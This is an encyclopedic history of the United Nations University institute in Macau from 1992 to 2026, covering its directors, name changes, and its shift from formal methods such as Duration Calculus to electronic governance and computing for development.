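# The directors of the United Nations University Institute in Macau, 1992 to 2026

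## Who has led the institute, and when?

The United Nations University Institute in Macau does research and training on digital technology and its uses in developing countries. It is part of the United Nations University (UNU), a network of institutes within the UN system headquartered in Tokyo. Seven people have been director since the institute opened in 1992, and an eighth ran it for about two years as interim head. The institute has had three names in that time, and its work has moved from software proved correct by mathematics to the governance of artificial intelligence.

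Unlike an ordinary university, UNU mainly conducts research into "the pressing global problems of human survival, development and welfare", and it also provides postgraduate training. The UN General Assembly adopted its constitution, United Nations University's *UNU Charter* (1973), under the joint sponsorship of the UN and UNESCO. UNU had no explicit power to grant degrees until the Charter was amended in 2009. The Charter also commits UNU to building up scientific communities in developing countries and easing the isolation that might drive scholars there to move abroad. At the end of 2020, UNU had 14 institutes in 12 countries, each with its own subject and its own agreement with a host country (United Nations University, 2021).

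The Macau institute grew out of two scoping studies that UNU carried out between 1987 and 1989. They concluded that an institute for computing in developing countries could help support the needs of the UN and its member states, as UNU's Rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, recalls in the thirtieth-anniversary booklet by Jesus (2023). The UNU Council, the university's governing board, then founded the International Institute for Software Technology (UNU-IIST) on 12 March 1991, and it opened in July 1992. Its first director, the Danish computer scientist Dines Bjørner, set out the case for it in a paper that year. Developing countries were acquiring computers quickly, but most had few software companies, and they lacked programmers and programming teachers. Bjørner also thought that these countries needed to write their own software, partly because imported programs did not suit local languages and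 conditions.

Macau was then under Portuguese administration and due to return to China in 1999. The institute was based on an agreement between the UN and the governments of Macau, Portugal and China. The Macau authorities supplied the premises and subsidised housing for the institute's trainees. The staff first worked on the 18th floor of the Banco Luso building, then moved in 1999 to Casa Silva Mendes, a colonial-style house on the slopes of Guia Hill. Local support continued after the handover, and the Macao Foundation, a public body in the territory, is the executing institution for the protocol on the institute's operations, as the foundation's president notes in the same booklet.

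### What the director decides

The Charter places each UNU institute "under the authority of a Director", and the Rector, who heads UNU, appoints that director on behalf of the UN Secretary-General. United Nations University's *Vacancy Announcement Director (D-1)* (2018) gives the fullest account of the job in Macau. D-1 is a senior UN staff grade. The director is the institute's chief academic and administrative officer, who develops and directs the programme of work, oversees the recruitment of staff, fellows and trainees, and builds partnerships with universities, think tanks and companies.

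The director must also raise money. UNU receives nothing from the UN's regular budget, so its institutes depend on host-country contributions, endowment income and project grants. The Macau institute's core budget came from investment income on a US$30 million endowment, according to an earlier advertisement for the directorship. The 2018 announcement nonetheless asked for a strategy "to diversify funding and to grow the institute", and for candidates who had already raised funds internationally.

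These are wide powers, but the director exercises them "under the direction of the Rector". One article of the Charter says that directors "collaborate" with the Rector, though another makes them responsible to the Rector alone. The Council approves UNU's budget and work programme on the Rector's proposal, and it decides whether to set up an institute. Each institute also has a board or committee that advises on its research themes, management and fundraising. Both the Rector and the director sit on it.

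A director can therefore change a good deal within an institute's mandate, above all through hiring, but others largely control the mandate. The 2018 terms also limit a director's tenure, normally to four years, with the possibility of one more term of up to four years if performance is satisfactory. The Rector appoints the director after consulting the advisory board and the chair of the Council.

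### Three names

The institute was UNU-IIST from its founding until 2014. That year, UNU established the Institute on Computing and Society (UNU-CS) to supersede it, according to UNU's January 2015 press release, *Prof. Michael Best Appointed Director of UNU Institute on Computing and Society*. UNU's date of 2014 is the better one for the change, though some accounts use 2015, when the new institute got a director.

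The change from UNU-CS to the present name is harder to date because no announcement of it has been found, and the available web notices and job advertisements do not quite agree. United Nations University's *Temporary Relocation* (2018), a notice dated 5 November 2018 about a move to borrowed offices during building work, already uses the present name. But United Nations University's *Vacancy Announcement Head of Research (P4)* (2019), with a closing date of 31 July 2019, still uses the old name, "Institute on Computing and Society".

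United Nations University's *Vacancy Announcement Visiting Senior Research Fellows* (2019), which appears to be later, uses the name "Institute in Macau" and a new email address to match, but its reference number still contains the letters CS. By May 2020, the reference number in United Nations University's *Vacancy Announcement Offsite Consultant* (2020) used MACAU instead, but the instructions at the end still directed applicants to a mailbox with "cs" in its name.

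The name most likely changed formally in the second half of 2019. The November 2018 notice may have the geographical name because people were already using it informally, or because somebody updated the web page later. A job advertisement with a closing date is firmer evidence, since nobody has much reason to revise it after that date.

UNU now treats all three names as belonging to one institute. Its *UNU@50 History* lists UNU-IIST under 1992 and describes it as "now colloquially known as UNU Macau". UN documents often spell the city "Macao", hence the variant "UNU-Macao".

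### The directors

The table gives every known head of the institute. Dates are to the year unless a more exact one is available.

| Head | In office | Field | Earlier post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dines Bjørner | Summer 1992–1997 | Software engineering and formal methods (the mathematical specification and proof of programs) | Professor, Technical University of Denmark |
| Zhou Chaochen | 1997–2002 | Formal methods for real-time systems | Principal research fellow, UNU-IIST |
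| Armando Haeberer | 2002–2003 | Software engineering and logic | Earlier career at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro |
| Chris George (interim) | 2003–2005 | Formal methods | Research staff, UNU-IIST |
| Mike Reed | 2005–2010 | Mathematics and the theory of concurrent programs | Oxford University Computing Laboratory |
| Peter Haddawy | 2010–2013 | Artificial intelligence and medical informatics | Professor and vice president for academic affairs, Asian Institute of Technology, Thailand |
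| Nobody identified | 2014 to mid-January 2015 | | |
| Michael L. Best | 17 January 2015–2018 | Information and communication technologies for development | Associate professor, Georgia Institute of Technology |
| Jingbo Huang | Since 2018 | Communication, computing and technology in education | Senior roles in the UN system, including the UN Secretariat, UNDP, UNESCO and the UN System Staff College |

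According to Jesus, Bjørner arrived in Macau in the summer of 1992, after 15 years building up European research projects and a research centre in Denmark. He was still in charge in September 1995, when a new research fellow, Tomasz Janowski, arrived.

Zhou, who had worked at the institute under Bjørner, succeeded him. Haeberer came next, from outside the institute, and died in February 2003 after a very short time in the post. George, who was already on the staff, then ran the institute until Reed arrived from Oxford in 2005.

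### Disputed dates and interim periods

*Peter Haddawy*, a biography on the website of the University of Victoria, where he is an adjunct professor, gives Haddawy's term as 2010 through 2013 and has him at Mahidol University in Thailand since 2014. This is evidence against some lists of directors, which keep him in office until 2015 and make Best his direct successor.

UNU's search for a successor fits that chronology. *UN University Seeks Innovative Director for Software Technology Institute in Macao*, an advertisement forwarded to a mailing list by a researcher signing as ed, gave a closing date of 15 January 2014. UNU wanted a director for the "complete renewal" of UNU-IIST, who would set its vision and hire its staff. The later date of 2015 probably arose because someone assumed that Haddawy stayed until the next known director started.

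The two years matter because the institute was refounded during them. If Haddawy had stayed until 2015, he would have been director when UNU-CS replaced UNU-IIST in 2014. On the better dating, he had already left and Best had not yet arrived. Haddawy may well have helped plan the new institute, since UNU was already advertising for a renewal of the institute at about the time he left.

It is not known who ran the institute that year. Best became director on 17 January 2015, a year and two days after applications closed, and no document naming an acting head for the months between has come to light. Headquarters may have managed the institute from Tokyo, or a member of staff may have run it, but there is no evidence for either. Janowski, who by then led the institute's work on electronic governance, is not an obvious candidate, because he left for Portugal in 2014 to head a new UNU unit there.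 Few others can have remained by the end, since Best recalled in a farewell interview, United Nations University's *End of an Era*, that when he arrived the entire staff was himself and one finance person.

That near-empty building helps to explain why UNU's interview describes Best as "the First Director of UNU Institute in Macau", and also as its inaugural and founding director, although six people had run an institute in Macau before him. The description made sense in 2015, when UNU had just launched UNU-CS as a new institute with Best as its first director. It became misleading when the present name replaced UNU-CS, because UNU dates the institute of that name to 1992. As UNU now counts it, the institute's founding director was Bjørner, who founded UNU-IIST, and Best was the first director after the refounding.

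Best returned to Georgia Tech when the leave of absence it had given him in 2015 ran out, but the date he left the institute is less clear. The interview is undated, but he probably gave it before 5 November 2018, when the staff moved out for renovations to the institute's building, because he expected that work to start "very soon". UNU had already begun looking for a replacement, with applications due by 15 August 2018 and the new director expected in Macau by January 2019 at the latest.

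According to a note at the end of the interview, headquarters had "a transitional arrangement in place" and a committee of experts was leading a global search. The note does not name anyone in temporary charge. United Nations University's official profile, *Jingbo Huang*, lists Huang as leading the institute since 2018.

Both accounts could be true. Huang may have run the institute under the transitional arrangement and then won the competition for the permanent post, or she may have been selected through the search quickly enough to start before the end of the year. The profile dates the start of her leadership, which may differ from the date of her formal appointment as director. No notice of that appointment has been found, and its exact date and terms are unknown. It is safest to say that she has led the institute since some point in 2018.

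United Nations University's current staff list, *Experts*, lists Huang as the director. If UNU appointed her on the terms it advertised, and her first term began around the turn of 2019, two full terms would run until about the turn of 2027. The limit is normal but not absolute, so UNU may have made other arrangements. She has already led the institute longer than any of her predecessors, none of whom stayed much beyond five years.

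## Why did the first directors build an institute for provably correct software?

Everyone who ran the Macau institute between 1992 and 2010 worked on formal methods (the mathematical specification and proof of programs) or something close to them. The institute had the broader task of helping developing countries produce sophisticated software themselves. In his short memoir *The Origin of the ProCoS Project*, Bjørner (2025) writes that he "chose" to do this by spreading advanced development methods and the science behind them.

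Bjørner had also worked on the plans for the institute before UNU recruited him as its director in May 1991. Some years earlier, he had written a report for the first of UNU's two scoping studies, which settled what subjects a new institute could cover.

### What formal methods are

Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. Its specification might state that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, and that no number is smaller than the one before it. A tester runs the program on many lists and looks for mistakes. Someone using formal methods tries to prove, from the text of the program, that the specification holds for every possible list.

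Proving software correct is attractive because, as the survey *Formal Methods in Industry* explains, a proof is conclusive in a way that testing and inspection are not. But it is conclusive only at the level of detail at which the system is described. A proof about the program will not reveal a faulty sensor or a specification that describes the wrong behaviour. In the 1990s proofs also took a great deal of skilled labour, and many programmers doubted that ordinary projects could afford them. Bjørner was proposing these methods for countries that had few programmers.

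### Bjørner's career before Macau

Bjørner trained as an electronics engineer and joined IBM in 1962, where he first designed hardware. *Biography*, a page on the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) website that reads as if he wrote it himself, dates his interest in programming methods to his time at IBM's Vienna laboratory, which he left in 1975. He and his colleagues there were writing a mathematical description of PL/I, a large programming language, and this work led to the Vienna Development Method (VDM). A developer using VDM first writes a mathematical model of the data and of what each operation must achieve, then moves towards working code in steps, showing that each step is faithful to the one before.

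Back in Denmark, Bjørner took a chair at DTU in 1976, and in 1979 he and his colleague Christian Gram started the Dansk Datamatik Center, a software research centre. Its staff wrote formal descriptions of two programming languages, CHILL for telecommunications and Ada for embedded systems, and built compilers for both. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run. According to DTU, the centre's Ada compiler was the first European one that the US Department of Defense officially validated. The validation is probably the best evidence that Bjørner's methods could produce industrial software, because it came from a customer.

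From 1985 to 1989, Søren Prehn and Chris George led the next project, RAISE (Rigorous Approach to Industrial Software Engineering), which produced a specification language and tools for it. Both men later worked in Macau.

ProCoS (Provably Correct Systems) was the project that mattered most for the institute's theoretical work. In November 1987 Bjørner gave a talk in Belgium on how his centre developed compilers. During the coffee break afterwards, the Oxford computer scientist Tony Hoare asked for Bjørner's notebook and wrote a problem in it. Given a programming language and a notation for designing chips, each with an exact mathematical meaning, the problem was to find a chip and a way of translating programs for it, such that a translated program never does anything the original program does not allow. Hoare wondered whether this could become a project for ESPRIT, the European research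 programme in information technology. It became ProCoS, which started in 1989 with groups in Denmark, Oxford, Kiel and Oldenburg. They wanted a chain of proofs from a system's requirements through the program and the compiler to the hardware.

Bjørner therefore came to Macau with a method, a set of tools and a network, and he hired from that network. He started on 1 July 1992. Prehn joined him on 1 August, Zhou Chaochen, from ProCoS, on 1 September, and George later. DTU says Bjørner had "a rather free hand" at the institute, and these appointments support that description.

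### Why developing countries?

In his founding paper, apparently *A Role for UNU/IIST* (1992), Bjørner argued that poorer countries needed this kind of computer science. The paper, which United Nations University keeps in its web archive, starts from the shortage of programmers and the need for software in local languages. Bjørner limited the institute to "intellectual" technology transfer, meaning knowledge, prototypes and awareness of tools, and left supplying computers to the World Bank and other funders.

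Bjørner thought that newcomers could catch up because software technology was "in its infancy". He also argued that the most advanced industrial countries demanded a quality of software that developers could reach only with rather advanced techniques, so a country that learned those techniques could compete for exports. This was the most doubtful step in his argument, since most commercial software in rich countries sold without proofs. He made a related case in the name of "self-reliance" in *From Research to Practice* (1992), presented at a world computing congress in Madrid the same year.

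The founding paper sets out a programme wider than formal methods, with short courses for people who only use software in the least developed countries, courses for managers, consultancy for the UN, and a free bulletin on new products. But its account of how professionals should develop software is all about mathematical modelling and proof, and its long list of methods to teach includes RAISE and VDM. The projects that Jesus lists for 1993 to 1997 are also ambitious: software for Vietnam's finance ministry, a radio telephone system for the Philippines, text processing for Mongolian and other scripts, and train dispatching for China. In *New Software Development* (1996), Bjørner also reviewed what governance and public administration might need from software, eight years before the institute started its electronic governance programme.

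### The Fellows

The institute could not train thousands of programmers, so Bjørner planned to train a few people very well and send them home to teach and lead projects.

1. Members of staff went to a university in a developing country, at first in China and later in Vietnam, India, the Philippines and elsewhere, and lectured for two weeks. They encouraged questions and put answering them properly ahead of getting through the material.
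2. The lecturers picked two to four people from each course. Bjørner recalls that they chose the participants "who asked probing questions".
3. Those chosen became UNU-IIST Fellows and came to Macau, usually by September, for 12 to 18 months and sometimes longer. All the staff lectured to them for the first month.
4. During that month each Fellow joined one of two groups and settled on a topic. The Programming Methodology Group, under Bjørner and later George, built software for particular uses. Zhou's group did more theoretical work, mostly on a logic called Duration Calculus.

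Each staff member typically supervised three Fellows. Staff and Fellows met at weekly seminars, along with visiting scientists who stayed for up to six months.

By Bjørner's count, more than 60 young scholars came to the institute as Fellows between 1993 and 1997, from countries including China, Vietnam, India, Mongolia, Nepal, Argentina, Cameroon, Nigeria and both Koreas. They stayed for 12 to 18 months, so about 12 to 18 Fellows were there at a time. That was a small number for an institute serving the whole developing world, so its influence depended almost entirely on what the Fellows did after they left.

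Bjørner told Jesus that Fellows left as good as the best candidates from the best Western universities, that many now lead their home institutions, and that Fellows and staff together published more refereed papers "by far" than any comparable institute. He gives no figures and doesn't name the institutes he is comparing it with. The first claim is also hard to judge because the lecturers picked the sharpest two to four people in a room, who would have become good graduates whatever they were taught.

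In his memoir, he claims more specifically that the institute's work led to main courses and research directions at several Chinese and some Indian universities. He names East China Normal University. He Jifeng, who spent some years at UNU-IIST, has worked there. The claim can be checked, but so far it is the founder's own account.

Praise from elsewhere tends to come from people close to Bjørner. Masaryk University reported that when Formal Methods Europe, an association for the field, made him a fellow in 2021, its committee commended him for promoting formal methods around the world and influencing many scientists' careers. The committee knew the field well, but Bjørner had co-founded the association's predecessor, and the committee was praising him for advancing the association's own cause.

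### Dispatching trains in China

The railway project is the main example of the institute doing what Bjørner had promised. His founding paper had listed railway control as a possible application, and China's Ministry of Railways became a partner. Four Chinese Fellows came on secondment from Beijing and Shanghai and stayed more than two years.

The project covered a 600-kilometre section of the main Beijing to Guangzhou line, between Zhengzhou and Wuhan. Traffic there was heavy and growing with the economy. Dispatchers worked from a "running map", a timetable drawn as a diagram, with time on one axis, stations on the other, and a line for each train. When a train ran late, the dispatcher had to redraw its line, which could create a conflict with the next train and force the dispatcher to move that line too. The project aimed to have a computer prepare and update the map.

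This suits formal methods quite well. A dispatcher can state the rules for an acceptable running map exactly, and a mistake in applying them could be dangerous. The Fellows took the work as far as running code, and Bjørner says they focused throughout on correctness, including how the software held up under stress. The work led to a chapter, *Scheduling and Rescheduling of Trains* (1999), in a book on industrial uses of formal methods. Jonathan Bowen, one of the book's two editors, was a colleague from ProCoS.

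It is unclear whether the railway used the software. Bjørner told Jesus that "several" of the institute's projects led to deployed software, but did not say which. In the same booklet, the president of the Macao Foundation credits the institute with one of China's first computer-based railway scheduling solutions, but he was congratulating an institute that his foundation supports. There is no known account from the ministry or its dispatchers. The safest reading is that the project produced working software and four well-trained engineers, with an unknown effect on Chinese trains.

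### Zhou and Duration Calculus

Zhou, who succeeded Bjørner in 1997, had studied mathematics at Peking University and worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. From 1982 he spent several winters at Bjørner's department in Denmark, three months at a time. Bjørner then invited him and his family for half a year, starting on 1 July 1989.

On 3 and 4 June the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, which put the visit in doubt. Bjørner recalls spending perhaps all of the next day writing a fax of less than a page to two contacts in Beijing, one of them the director of a military research centre. In it he explained that ProCoS had been approved and would study safety-critical systems. Both men replied within 24 hours that the whole family would come. Bjørner writes that the six months turned into four years, but Zhou joined him in Macau after closer to three. Zhou divided that time between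 Denmark and Oxford, where Hoare worked.

Duration Calculus dates from these years. In Bjørner's account, Zhou, Hoare and Anders Ravn spent an hour at a whiteboard after a colleague's talk at a ProCoS meeting in Viborg, Denmark, on the brief "spikes" that occur in electrical switching circuits and upset their logic. Zhou writes in *An introduction to duration calculus* that a ProCoS case study of a gas burner showed that nobody had properly studied how long a system spends in a given state, and that the project began work on a logic for this in 1990. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because a spike that lasts no time adds nothing to the total time spent in a state. Zhou, Hoare and Ravn published the result in *A Calculus of Durations* (1991).

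The gas burner is still the best example of what the logic does. Gas leaks whenever it flows without a flame. Some leaking is unavoidable, because gas must flow for a moment before it can ignite and the burner needs time to detect that a flame has gone out. Ventilation can carry off small amounts, so the requirement is that gas may leak for at most one twentieth of any period of at least 60 seconds.

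Hansen and Zhou, in *Duration Calculus*, express this by defining a function, Leak(t), which is 1 when gas is leaking at time t and 0 when it is not. The integral of Leak over a period is then the total number of seconds of leaking in it. For every period from time b to time e, the requirement is:

**if e − b ≥ 60, then 20 × ∫ Leak(t) dt ≤ e − b** (integrating from b to e)

In the notation of the calculus, with ℓ for the length of the period, the rule is written ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20∫Leak ≤ ℓ. Without the 60-second minimum, every leak would break the rule as soon as it started. A one-second leak, for example, takes up a tenth of a ten-second period, and the rule allows only a twentieth.

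An engineer cannot build a burner directly from this formula, since the burner would have to keep track of every possible period at once. The designers instead propose two simple rules. No leak may last longer than 1 second, and at least 30 seconds must pass between leaks. They then have to prove that a burner obeying both rules always meets the requirement.

Westphal (2014) gives a short proof in *Real-Time Systems*, a lecture course at the University of Freiburg. No 30-second stretch can contain parts of two leaks, because the gap between them alone takes up 30 seconds, so each stretch contains at most 1 second of leaking. A longer period of L seconds can be cut into 30-second pieces, the last of which may be shorter. There are fewer than L/30 + 1 pieces, so gas leaks for less than L/30 + 1 seconds. The limit is L/20 seconds, which is L/60 more than L/30. Once L reaches 60, L/60 is at least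 1, so the leaking stays within the limit.

Suppose the burner leaks as much as the rules allow, from second 0 to 1, from 31 to 32, from 62 to 63, and so on. In the first 60 seconds it leaks for 2 seconds, and the limit is 3. It comes closest to the limit at 63 seconds, when it has leaked for 3 seconds and the limit is 3.15. By 94 seconds it has leaked for 4 seconds, and the limit is 4.7. Over a long time it leaks for one second in 31, or about 3.2% of the time, and the limit is 5%.

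All of this happens before anybody writes the control program, so the designers learn early that their two rules are good enough, though not whether the flame sensor can detect a failure within a second. Westphal warns his students that the method looks "too simple to be practical" and lists the usual obstacles, such as requirements that the physical equipment makes impossible to meet.

There is good evidence from outside the institute for Duration Calculus, unlike for the Fellows programme. A mathematical database's entry for the paper by Zhou and colleagues lists more than 100 related publications, including work on adaptive cruise control and cooperating traffic systems. Freiburg was teaching the logic more than 20 years after its invention. Engineers can also use it without learning the notation. *Duration Calculus*, a guide to the requirements-checking tool Hanfor, describes how the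 software translates structured English sentences into a small part of the logic.

The logic also had critics. Leslie Lamport, who designed a rival notation called TLA+, acknowledged in *Hybrid Systems in TLA* that Duration Calculus seemed to work well for real-time properties, but objected that it could not express simple "liveness" properties, which state that something will eventually happen, such as the burner lighting. A formula about a fixed period cannot refer to what comes after it. Lamport also thought that specialised languages tend to suit one kind of problem and fail on others. Proofs by hand are also slow, but *Model-Checking Discrete Duration Calculus* showed that a computer can check formulas in a restricted part of the logic, which is enough for the gas burner.

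Zhou changed little when he became director. Bowen (1999), in *Beijing takes the software pearl in Macau's crown*, describes a staff whose expertise was "largely in the area of formal methods" and a programme of intensive courses followed by supervised projects, much as under Bjørner. Bowen had spent that summer at the institute and had drawn the ProCoS logo, so he was sympathetic but well placed to know what the staff did. He also describes help for countries that had no undergraduate degree in computer science. The institute's record for 2000 to 2003 includes projects on curricula and on building up computer science departments, as well as projects on real-time systems and formal techniques.

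### Haeberer, George and Reed

Armando Haeberer had worked with the institute for years before he joined its staff. According to UNU Update's *Sudden death of IIST head Armando Haeberer* (2003), he first worked with it in 1995, when he organised its cooperation with Brazil's national research council. He joined its board in 1998 and chaired the board from 1999 to 2002. An Argentine, he had divided his career between universities and industrial research in South America and Europe.

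Haeberer took office on 1 November 2002. On 11 February 2003, not long after a heart attack, he collapsed and died on the ferry to Hong Kong. He had been director for just over 100 days, so no project can fairly be credited to him. His friend Maibaum (2003) wrote *In Memoriam Armando Martín Haeberer* for the volume *Formal Methods at the Crossroads: From Panacea to Foundational Support*. The subtitle suggests that people in the field had by then lowered their expectations somewhat.

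George, who ran the institute for the next two years, was closely tied to its origins. He had co-led RAISE in the 1980s and taken over the Programming Methodology Group from Bjørner. Yet the electronic governance programme, the institute's first big departure from formal methods, began under him in 2004.

When UNU appointed a permanent director in 2005, it again chose a mathematician who worked on software. Mike Reed had doctorates in pure mathematics from Auburn University in Alabama and in computation from Oxford, where he had held a fellowship since 1986. United Nations University's *Mike Reed appointed director of software institute* (2005) also mentions research posts at NASA and the US Naval Research Laboratory. Like Bjørner, Reed had tried to sell mathematical techniques as well as study them, co-founding a company, Formal Systems (Europe), that applied them to software and hardware.

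The main formal methods project of his time was rCOS, a method for building software out of components. Programmers often assemble large systems from parts that other people wrote and whose code they may not be able to see. In rCOS, each component comes with a precise statement of what it needs from its surroundings and what it does in return. A developer can replace a component with a more detailed or different one after proving that the new one still satisfies the original statement. The idea of moving from specification to code in proven steps goes back to VDM, and rCOS applies it to the object-oriented and component-based programs that industry had since started to write.

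Zhiming Liu, who had joined the staff in 2002, was the leading figure in rCOS in Macau and developed it with He Jifeng and others, so Reed did not bring it with him. Liu stayed until 2013, working under Haeberer, George, Reed and Reed's successor, Peter Haddawy. Formal methods research continued partly because UNU kept appointing directors who approved of it, and partly because the researchers doing the work stayed longer than the directors did.

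By then the institute was working on other things besides formal methods. Jesus lists rCOS under 2007, along with the environmental project WaterBase and the institute's first international conference on electronic governance. The 2008 list includes open-source software for environmental and health applications. The 2009 list still includes component-based software engineering, along with an evaluation of training for government officials.

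## Why was the software institute replaced by one on computing and society?

The institute began to move away from formal methods ten years before UNU replaced it. Tomasz Janowski, a researcher rather than a director, led the move. He had come to Macau in 1995, soon after a doctorate in computer science at Warwick, to research and teach applied formal methods. He resigned in 2002 for personal reasons and went home to Poland. In February 2004 he returned to lead eMacao, a project to help the Macau government use digital technology in its own work and in its dealings with citizens. The subject, electronic governance, was new to him and his team.

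### eMacao

Janowski told Jesus that the government rejected the first plan "a mere week or two" after he arrived. He concluded that a focus on technical issues was too narrow, and that the institute had to start from what government agencies needed rather than from its own research interests.

The new project therefore started with interviews. Every day for six weeks, the team of computer scientists questioned managers and technical staff, from 44 agencies in all. They cross-checked the answers and presented the results to a conference of all the agency directors at the institute in 2005. They had found that the main obstacles to electronic government lay outside computing. Their report ranked directives and laws as the most important issues facing the agencies, followed by cooperation between agencies, with technology last.

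Much of what followed was training and advice. In one seven-month course, the government's IT staff built software prototypes and got to know people in other agencies. The University of Macau and four other local institutions also took part in the project. The team's research also turned to administration. *Coordination Offices for e-Government*, by Estevez, Janowski and colleagues, starts from the premise that governments need to reorganise themselves and redesign procedures within and between agencies before they can gain much from the technology.

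The original project ended in 2006. A longer programme of 22 projects followed and ran until 2014. In *從集中式到分散式集群架構*, an article on the design of Macau's government computer systems, 張 (2017) counts only a little over ten projects, but covers just the first two years and a three-year second phase. 張, writing from outside the institute, also confirms that it did most of the work in the first phase.

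How much government in Macau improved is harder to judge. Janowski believes that the programme raised the agencies' capacity and got them talking to one another. Macau's Commission of Audit was much less impressed with the territory's progress. According to the Macau Daily Times, it found that the civil service bureau had put more than 237 million patacas into a group of electronic government projects, and that only 64% of such projects were completed between 2001 and 2016. The commission examined the bureau, not the institute's advice, so its findings do not show that eMacao failed, but they do suggest that serious delays persisted after a decade of training and planning.

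The team also worked in Colombia, where it helped the government create the post of government chief information officer and set up a training programme with two local universities. Janowski says more than 2,000 officers trained under that programme now lead technology projects across the country. He estimates that the institute trained well over 1,000 people, from IT staff in Macau to cabinet ministers in Kyrgyzstan and the Maldives. His figures count the people trained and don't measure what they went on to achieve.

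In 2007 the institute set up a centre for electronic governance and held the first International Conference on Theory and Practice of Electronic Governance (ICEGOV) in Macau. Janowski wanted a conference that made development central to the field. The first one drew 180 participants, 148 of them from 44 countries outside Macau, and later ones were held in Cairo, Bogotá, Beijing and other cities. According to ICEGOV, Mike Reed, the institute's director at the time, was one of the first conference's two general co-chairs, so he evidently supported the programme, although Janowski ran it.

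The other co-chair was Sharon Dawes, who had founded a centre for research on government technology at the state university in Albany, New York. She came to the institute through its electronic governance programme, joined the board that advised on the institute's research, and was chairing it by March 2011.

### Haddawy's new mission

Peter Haddawy, who became director in 2010, was the first permanent director from outside formal methods and related fields. He had a degree in mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, and he ran an artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee until 2002, according to the University of Victoria. He then moved to the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand, where he became vice president for academic affairs in 2005.

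The institute drew up a new five-year plan in his first year. It would apply information and communication technologies to problems of sustainable development instead of training computer scientists for developing countries. IISD's *UNU Reviews Research on ICT for Sustainable Development* (2011) lists the plan's four themes as education, governance, health and poverty.

The University at Albany's *Sharon Dawes Named Advisory Board Chair for United Nations University Institute* (2011) gives the clearest explanation for the change. The institute had trained computer scientists to go home and teach the next generation, but by 2011 traditional universities were "playing that role in places like India and Singapore". On this view, at least those places no longer needed the institute for its original purpose.

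This argument is reasonable for India, one of the first countries where Bjørner's staff had lectured. It is weaker for poorer countries that had also sent Fellows, such as Nepal. It also explains why the institute might stop training computer scientists, but not why it should take up sustainable development. That choice matched headquarters' policy. According to UNU Council's report on the university's work in 2012, *Доклад Совета Университета Организации Объединенных Наций о работе Университета* (2013), UNU's strategic plan for 2011 to 2014 placed all of its research under the general heading of sustainability.

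The new mission also changed the training. In September 2012 the institute and the University of Pisa started a joint doctoral programme in information and communication technology for sustainable development. They chose seven students from about 300 applicants, according to IISD (2012). The students spent their first semester in Macau, where their courses included climate change, energy and sustainability modelling, and were to spend the second in Pisa before starting their research. The programme was one of UNU's first doctoral programmes after UNU gained the power to grant degrees. Its first intake was smaller than the groups of Fellows that Bjørner had usually had in Macau.

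### Did Haddawy bring AI to the institute?

Haddawy's expertise in AI seems to have had little effect on the programme. The UNU Council describes the institute's work in 2012 on governance, poverty, health, cities and universities, but presents none of it as AI research. The anniversary booklet's list of projects for 2010 to 2012 does not mention AI either. Some projects may have used AI techniques under another name, but AI was not a theme of the institute.

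His other field, medical informatics, fits the programme better. The institute and the University of Macau ran a three-year project on keeping electronic medical records confidential, funded by Macau's science and technology development fund. In Laos, the institute worked with the ministry of agriculture and the University of Bremen on software to support local efforts against poverty. The ministry received a first version in February 2012 and later used it in eight southern provinces. Much of the rest of the programme was on electronic governance. It included studies of "smart cities" and of chief information officers, and the institute presented the results to the Macau government.

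Haddawy's experience as a university administrator influenced the institute more visibly than his research did. In October 2010 he appeared in New York at the launch of the Global Research Benchmarking System, a free database that lets universities compare their research with that of others. UN News' *New UN-backed benchmarking system gives greater weight to university research* (2010) reports that the system was created because existing rankings were very influential but did not give universities the information they needed to improve. The institute led the project jointly with a centre at Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *New database aims to bolster university research on global scale*. By May 2012 the project had published results for 1,343 universities in the Asia-Pacific region, North America and Europe. It was a more natural project for Haddawy, who had just spent five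 years in charge of academic affairs at a university, than for an institute of software technology.

Haddawy may have seen the post mainly as administration. Mahidol University, his next employer, counts his time at UNU among the eight years he spent in high-level administrative posts before he came to Thailand to "once again focus on" research in AI and medical informatics. If he did see it that way, that would explain why he ran the institute for about four years without making AI, his own specialty, one of its subjects.

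### The renewal of 2014

UNU advertised for a director to renew the institute when the five-year plan still had more than a year to run. Candidates needed a doctorate in computer science or a related subject, and a strong research record in an area that mattered to developing societies, such as health, education, agriculture or disaster management. They also needed fundraising experience. UNU did not ask for a background in software engineering, although the institute was still named after software technology.

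In a covering note, ed called the job a chance to build a programme "from the ground up" in ICTD (information and communication technologies for development), the study of how computing can serve poorer societies. ed also suggested that it might suit someone who could take a few years' leave from a tenured post, which is a good description of the person UNU eventually chose.

UNU does not seem to have explained publicly why the institute needed to be renewed. In its January 2015 press release, it credited UNU-IIST with "a twenty-year history of developing research capacities in computer science" but gave no reason for replacing it. The short account of the institute in UNU's fiftieth-anniversary history does not mention UNU-CS. Any explanation therefore has to rest on what else was happening at the time.

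Within about two years, the institute in Macau lost its senior researchers and, with them, both of its established lines of research. Zhiming Liu, of the rCOS project, left in 2013, and Janowski and his colleagues in electronic governance left in 2014. Janowski's new unit, UNU-EGOV in Guimarães, Portugal, took over ICEGOV, and Elsa Estevez joined him there. UNU-EGOV (2025) describes its role as advising governments, maintaining networks of researchers and policymakers, and following developments in digital governance.

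By January 2014, UNU had already advertised for a director to renew the institute, so the departure of Janowski's group that year cannot have first prompted the renewal, though he recalls that the institute "went into restructuring" after the group left. UNU may have planned the two together, so that electronic governance would be housed separately and the Macau institute could work on something new.

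A new Rector, David Malone, took office at UNU in March 2013. The university records that in 2014 it merged two sustainability institutes and opened UNU-EGOV and a centre for policy research. The refounding in Macau looks like part of this wider reorganisation, and headquarters had the authority to make the change. The evidence for this is circumstantial, but it is stronger than the evidence for any explanation based on Haddawy's performance, about which nothing is known.

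A shortage of money is another possible reason. At an annual return of 4%, the institute's US$30 million endowment would provide $1.2 million a year, enough for a small institute but not a large one. UNU's own endowment fund had also suffered in the financial crisis. According to the United Nations' *Financial report and audited financial statements* (2012), the fund lost $54.95 million on sales of securities in 2008 and 2009, then gained $14.77 million over the next two years, and stood at $295 million at the end of 2011. These figures cover UNU as a whole, so they do not show that the Macau institute was short of money. UNU was also offering the next director the chance to hire a team of researchers, which suggests it could pay for them.

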